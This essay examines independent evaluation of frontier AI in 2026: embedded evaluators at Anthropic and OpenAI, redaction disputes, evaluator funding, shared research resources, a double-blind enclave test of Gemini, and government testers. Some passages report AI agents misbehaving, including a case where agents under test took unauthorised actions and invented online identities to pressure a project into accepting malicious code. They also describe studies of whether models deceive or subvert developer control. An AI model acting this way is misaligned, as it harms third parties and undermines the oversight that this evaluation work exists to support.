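In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Anthropic has thus promised to show outsiders its techniques, which no American law requires.

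OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and whether to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

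*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes Reuters' report that, until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

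The sources are anonymous, but the companies' replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves some evaluators' reports, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI described a narrower power to remove details, and its later agreement with the non-profit Transluce is consistent with this. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which says that laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. The terms that METR and Transluce have described are much more restrictive.

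The power to redact matters most when a report discusses techniques. Another person told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a risk can overlap with what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property. If a new training method taught a model to conceal its plans, for example, the method would be both a valuable secret and the most important finding in the report.

### METR at Anthropic

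On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six people and that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

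Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and share their evidence and conclusions. This arrangement is reasonable for a new training algorithm but less convincing for compute, since seven weeks later Kaplan published an upper limit on the compute used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

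On 5 November, METR published an assessment based on this kind of deep access. It had used a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

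*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall effect above twofold plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

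Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but readers couldn't tell whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. An outsider needed the private report to see how much less precise the public version was. This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find problems that readers of published documents can't, even when nobody has lied.

The same assessment shows how little of what evaluators learn may reach the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still say where its conclusions depended on missing material, and it published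 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### The pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They would assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI also set out protocols on subjects including the scope of the work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

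Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' full chains of thought. They can also read selected evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

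OpenAI pays for computing, devices and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment for the work. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these removals significantly affected its conclusions, and will list which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined.

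The most restrictive term prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which leaves the public without an independent account of the models outsiders know least about. If Transluce found one that was as ready to break into other systems as the main model in the Hugging Face incident, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but not the public.

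Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That promise is much easier to keep than Altman's, because even an ordinary test before release might satisfy it.

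Apollo's pilot looked more ambitious. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation said that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months and study models throughout training, evaluation and internal use, under "scoped rules of access". It wanted to know:

- whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control
- whether tests can bring out such behaviour
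- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a warning that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

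Apollo has an interest in wider access and OpenAI has an interest in appearing to keep its promises, so neither account settles the matter. The phrase "scoped rules of access" in Apollo's own announcement left room for disagreement. But if Meinke's description is right, the pilot can't answer most of its questions. Studying one part of one training run could show whether that part rewarded bad behaviour, but would reveal almost nothing about what happens when OpenAI's staff use models for their daily work.

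Staffing would not be the main constraint. Six people working for four months would put in about 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident. The extra time would help only if the evaluators had enough material to examine.

Outsiders know about the dispute partly because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, OpenAI could have advertised a four-month independent assessment, and readers of a reassuring report would not have known how much the evaluators had seen.

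### When access becomes evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results of outside evaluators' access useful. Its title claim is correct, and METR's work at Anthropic shows why it matters who receives the evidence. The METR team saw internal data and could reason from it, but readers of its report mostly received METR's judgement because the report lacked the best evidence.

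That judgement still has some value, since METR has relevant expertise and disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers can rely on a trustworthy evaluator to report a number, but they have more reason to want the data when competent people could interpret it differently.

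In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives three reasons to publish the evidence itself. If the details are public, competitors can learn from one another's safety practices, and scientists with no stake in faster development can join the debate. Readers can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

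Cotra thinks METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, although it did not publish its prompts or code. The November assessment of Anthropic fell much further short. The difference probably has more to do with the subject than with METR. The Hugging Face report mainly covered what agents did, while the Anthropic assessment covered how quickly the company was improving its research, which rivals would like to know. If so, embedded evaluators will find it easier to publish evidence about behaviour than about techniques.

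People also disagree about what evaluators should do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and publish the results. Cotra criticizes this general approach, arguing that companies' current claims are too vague to verify and omit some important questions. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate like scientists, by forming hypotheses about risk and looking for evidence.

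Open-ended investigation and checking a company's specific claims are both useful for techniques, but at different stages. Open-ended investigation is more likely to reveal that a model's written reasoning needs protecting. The company can then make a claim about it that is specific enough to check. An evaluator with the records could confirm or refute "No grader in the final training run scored the model's written reasoning," whereas "We train our models to be honest" is too vague to check.

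It would also help if independent teams could repeat the evaluators' tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest here, because it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Tests are difficult to repeat inside a company, where the models and software may change soon after the evaluators leave. The company could preserve the version they tested, so that a second team could at least check the most disputed results.

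### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason not to upset the company, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free access to models. For an organisation that studies frontier AI, losing that access could be as damaging as losing a paying client.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks the necessary independence and staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some staff from AI laboratories. Gyges points out that such personal relationships could disqualify an accountant from an audit.

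METR was willing to say that Anthropic may have crossed its warning threshold, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to the company. But one mild disagreement can't show how METR would respond to something that threatened Anthropic's business. Gyges's point about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but an AI company can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

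Confidentiality also affects what evaluators say outside their reports. METR (2026) tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on laboratories, and to avoid sweeping statements such as "no laboratory has this capability." This is sensible because even a denial can reveal something, but it means the outsiders who know most about frontier companies may be the most restrained in public debate.

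The companies have reason to fear leaks. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and in May they tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data through a system it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Keeping the work on the company's own equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, reduces this risk without restricting what evaluators can conclude.

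Some of the other precautions would have greater drawbacks. An employee may not speak freely about a safety problem if a colleague is watching the interview. Barring individuals from working at two laboratories at once is reasonable, but barring whole organisations from doing so would be a mistake while so few are qualified. METR, for example, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when the company it evaluates pays it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need the company's money, but it may depend on donors with strong views about how dangerous AI is.

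Who chooses the evaluator can matter more than who pays. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any competent evaluator has an 80% chance of finding. If someone else assigns one evaluator, the company has a 20% chance of a clean report. If the company can quietly hire five and publish only the most favourable report, its chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms to prevent this. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and answer to an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation.

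Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that AI companies can safely pay outside evaluators if they don't choose them. Factories there used to hire and pay their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

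The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much pooled funding would achieve alone. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also easier than repeating a judgement about a model's motives. But the basic arrangement could work for AI. A 0.1% levy on a company's annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, enough to employ 40 evaluators for a year at $500,000 each, including overheads. An independent body could assign them and have a second team recheck part of their work.

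Frontier companies could set up such a fund voluntarily, as long as they didn't control the body that spent the money. Evaluators would still need a law or a binding contract to protect their access to a company after a critical report. Otherwise, a company that could no longer choose a friendlier evaluator could stop admitting evaluators altogether.

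## Shared resources for evaluating AI systems

Evaluators need test questions, software, computing power and models to experiment on, and a central fund could pay for these as well as salaries. What one evaluator builds is usually useful to the others.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. A published test result fits this description well. If an institute finds that a model can break into hospital networks, every hospital can act on the finding, whether or not it helped pay for the test. Such tests are therefore hard to fund. Suppose a test costs $2 million and the result is worth $200,000 to each of 50 organisations. The test is worth $10 million in total, but none of the 50 would pay for it alone, and each would rather let the others pay. The model's developer could afford the test but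 has a stake in the result.

Other resources for evaluation fit the definition less well, so they need different arrangements.

| Resource | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Main difficulty in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | Someone has to ration it |
| Test questions | Not until they leak | The more people use them, the likelier a leak |
| Evaluation software | No | Someone has to maintain it |
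| Fully open models | No | They are smaller than frontier models |
| Government test results | No | Governments may keep them secret |

### Public computing for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to give academics the computing power they lack. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on federal supercomputers with contributions from companies, and researchers apply for a share. At launch, its peak speed was about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly equal to that of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

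Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER, opened in the German town of Jülich in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of a similar generation. Researchers can apply for time on it through EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership. The table compares both machines with a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, assuming, as before, that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

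| System | Approximate number of chips | Time to do 10²⁶ FLOP with every chip |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, 2024 | 5,000 | 19 months |
| JUPITER, 2025 | 24,000 | 4 months |
| xAI's Memphis data centre, mid-2025 | 200,000 | 2 weeks |

JUPITER is about as large as the cluster that Vladimir Nesov guessed Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic could use a whole cluster for one model, while climate scientists and physicists also need time on JUPITER. No public programme will let academics train a frontier model any time soon.

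Evaluating a model takes far less computing power than training one. If a copy of a model with a trillion weights needs 16 chips, 5,000 chips could run about 300 copies at once. Public computing resources are therefore already large enough for much research on open-weight models, if evaluators get a reasonable share. For work on closed models, OpenAI promised the NAIRR pilot up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. The full amount would pay for about 110 experiments like the $9,000 comparison of two models described earlier.

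The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) serves more researchers with the same computing power by letting them share models as well as chips. Northeastern University leads the project with a $9 million grant from the National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded on a public supercomputer. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that specifies which internal values to read or change, and NDIF runs it while the model computes and sends back the results. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs 11 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Thirty research groups would need 330 chips to load their own copies, but with NDIF they can take turns on one copy.

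Researchers could download these particular weights anyway, but NDIF shows that white-box access can work without giving them a copy. A closed developer could offer the same kind of access.

### Fully open models

Researchers can't tell from weights alone how a developer trained a model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and checkpoints. The research group EleutherAI released an early family of such models, Pythia, in 2023. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and all were trained on their data in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each, so researchers can look up what data a model had been trained on by the time it learned something. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, extends this openness to post-training and has up to 32 billion weights.

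In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and three colleagues tested whether language models that answer arithmetic questions have learned arithmetic. They used GPT-J, an EleutherAI model with 6 billion weights, and two smaller models, all trained on a dataset called the Pile. Because the Pile was public, they could count how often each number appeared in it. They then gave the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with rare numbers as with common ones. On some tasks, however, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

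The researchers could not have done this with a model whose data was secret, because they could not have counted how often each number appeared in it. Their result also affects how people should read benchmark scores, since a model could do well on a test full of common numbers and fail when a customer's invoice contained rare ones. The result doesn't prove that frequency caused the difference, because common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes the sums easier.

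The size of that gap is weak evidence about today's frontier models, which are far better at arithmetic than GPT-J. A finding that a problem exists in small open models is more likely to carry over than a finding about how large the problem is. The size of an effect, and even its direction, can depend on the model's scale. Studies of small models may understate the harm from leaked test questions, for example, because leaked questions raise larger models' scores more.

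Researchers can look for such trends by repeating an experiment on models of several sizes, such as Pythia's, but they still have to extrapolate to frontier models. Apertus, the fully open model from a Swiss public consortium, has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier, training it took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of Nesov's revised guess for Claude Opus 4.

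Outsiders can test data filtering this way, for example. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data with and without material related to biological threats. The filtered models were about as capable in other areas. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. These results make a frontier developer's claim to have filtered its data more believable, and they suggest that the filter would protect less if the product could search the web. They can't show whether a much larger model would work out the missing facts from the remaining data.

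The best way to find out whether a result carries over to a closed model is to repeat the analysis on the developer's own data. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes a demonstration with the non-profit OpenMined in which outsiders queried a non-public training dataset. A developer could use a similar system to run Razeghi's count and return only the frequencies, which would reveal much less than publishing the data.

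Publishing data also carries legal risk. In 2023, after complaints from rights holders, hosts took down a part of the Pile containing about 200,000 books. Two years later, EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement with only public-domain and openly licensed text.

### Shared test sets and software

Two evaluators can give the same model the same questions and report very different scores. In 2023, staff at Hugging Face found that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on a standard multiple-choice benchmark with one evaluation program and 48.8% with another. The first program checked whether the model gave the right letter, while the second compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text. Neither method was unreasonable, but if two models were scored with different programs, the gap between their scores could reflect the software more than the models.

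Some research institutes share the software they use to evaluate AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute offers Inspect, the toolkit it uses to run its evaluations, for free, and it released more of its research software in June 2026. That month it also published RealityTest, a benchmark that tests in five languages whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. In Canada, the Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) tested 11 models on 16 benchmarks. The institute published the code along with the scores, so anyone who doubts a result can run the test again.

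Sharing the questions is harder, because public ones leak into training data. But fewer people can find the mistakes in secret questions. When outsiders rechecked part of the benchmark that Hugging Face had used, they estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors.

A common compromise is to publish some questions for practice and keep others for the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks, has a reserve of prompts for its AILuminate safety test that no model has processed. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that a platform the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in July 2026 will grade models in selected areas on data that only the platform provides. Developers would find it harder to prepare for the exact questions, but everyone would have to trust NIST to write good questions and keep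 them secret.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

A secret test question stops being secret once an evaluator sends it to a closed model. In August 2026, Google and AVERI described a trial that used a secure enclave to try to solve this problem. It is the most detailed public test of the idea, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

An enclave is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so even the company that owns the building can't read the data. Each chip also contains a secret number, set at the factory, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Changing the software changes the fingerprint, so someone who knows the expected fingerprint can check remotely that the machine is running the agreed program.

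An evaluation then takes seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the machine off but gets no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compares it with the expected one.
4. If their programs have to fit together, each side can supply a fake model or fake prompts for the other to practise with.
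5. Both sides upload their code and secret material. Either can black out parts of its code.
6. Each side reviews and approves what the other has uploaded.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result only to the people both sides have agreed on.

The blacked-out code is the hardest part. Google doesn't want to show an evaluator exactly how Gemini works, but hidden code could copy the evaluator's prompts and send them to Google. Even a secret program consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, so the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading all of it.

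AVERI used this system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AILuminate's reserve prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined wrote the software that coordinates the process. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Anthropic and the British government's testers tried the software in 2024, but only with GPT-2 and public data, so neither side had confidential material at stake.

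The 2026 trial involved real secrets but fell short of the design. Running Flash-Lite entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so Google kept some proprietary code that AVERI couldn't inspect and the enclave couldn't check against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. For that code, the guarantee against leaks depended partly on trusting Google.

AVERI also had to trust Google to confirm what the enclave was running. Google Cloud hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the report on its software. Google therefore helped to certify that the system kept the prompts hidden from Google itself. Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but couldn't build an identical copy to compare, because each build uses a private key. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an employer. The authors state these limits plainly,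 which makes the technical report more credible, but an outside security team should still test the system.

In October 2025, academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves. The attack is a reason to be cautious about Trask and colleagues' claim that someone who inspected the memory chips could not recover the data, because the Gemini trial used Intel's enclaves. An attacker needs physical access to the server, which a cloud company has. Nobody has suggested that Google did this, and it would have little reason to take that risk for a set of safety prompts, but a government with classified questions might want the server in its own building.

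Model size is another limit. Flash-Lite fitted on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 such chips, all exchanging encrypted data. Trask and colleagues plan to work on larger models next. They say encryption adds less than 5% computing overhead, but that figure comes from Nvidia's earlier measurements, and a large cluster could behave differently. So far, the main burden has been the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

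AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, so the public learned that such a test is possible but not how Gemini Flash-Lite performed. This confidentiality is acceptable for a first trial of a method. If it became normal, double-blind evaluation would protect the developer's and evaluator's secrets without anyone else learning whether the model was safe. Contracts for future tests should specify in advance which results will be public.

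Even a perfect enclave can't rule out that a model was already trained on similar questions, a limit shared by any set of new questions. It also doesn't prove that customers get the model that was tested, which would require comparing the tested weights with those in the live product. Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. This seems right, since leaking the questions from those tests would be most dangerous.

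### Government testers

Government institutes can act as shared evaluators, testing models at public expense with no product to sell. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. But the agency can buy a car without the carmaker's consent, while an institute needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased AI model.

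The American body, part of the Commerce Department, was created by the Biden administration in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024. PYMNTS's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Agree to US Government Oversight of New AI Models* (2026) reports that three more companies agreed in May 2026 to provide early access to their models, and that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

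The public has seen few of the results. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in 2025 the centre published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has since stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, and no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

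The White House has also taken more control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics told the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC News story, that political staff might change or suppress findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Both could happen. A better-funded centre would know more, but its work would be a public good only if it resumed publishing.

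The executive order of June 2026 creates a second, more secret system for testing models' hacking skills. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies will write a classified test. Developers whose models reach a classified threshold will be asked to give the government access to them for up to 30 days before any "trusted partner" gets access. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold and makes the final decision on which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the analysis, wants federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to check the assessments, because these centres don't depend on AI companies for money.

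The government has good reasons to classify the test questions, and some of the results could guide attackers. Hiding the framework for voluntary reviews is harder to justify. The government finished that framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Publishing who tests a model, for how long and with what access would let Congress judge whether 30 days is enough, without revealing any exploits.

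Britain's AI Security Institute, which also dates from 2023, publishes much more. For example, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the institute's May results for a version of Mythos Preview that few outsiders could use. The model completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Because the institute gave the number of attempts, readers can see how uncertain these rates are. The second result is good evidence that the model could complete the attack, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

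The institute has also disclosed its own failures. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that models the institute was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The institute said it knew of no real-world harm. Public testers evidently need the same safeguards as companies, but the disclosure lets other testers learn from the incident.

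### The dispute over who tests first

The UK AI Security Institute depends on American companies' willingness to share their models with it. This became a problem in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, without giving it to the institute first. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. The stated aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. An American official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new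 frontier model.

The practice had been less consistent than that. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier and received Mythos Preview in April. The request also came at a busy time. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that the two companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September.

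The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, it makes sense to give American agencies time to repair their systems before more people get the model. But the request put an institute that is better funded and still publishes behind one that had stopped publishing. If the American review took up all the time before release, the public would lose the independent results it was most likely to see.

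On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy and that companies could again share unreleased models with Britain, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

Governments could make their testing less fragile by sharing the work. Canada, France, Singapore and the EU's AI Office belong to a network of official evaluators that is drawing up common practices. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. If members used the same methods, one without access to a model could rely on another's tests. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) also calls for common standards and stronger national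 authorities, on the grounds that an international regulator is unrealistic in the near term.

Shared testing methods don't help evaluators outside the United States if they can't get access to the model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said the Mythos 5.1 episode showed that an institute relying on voluntary testing "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have much less force over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to American organisations.
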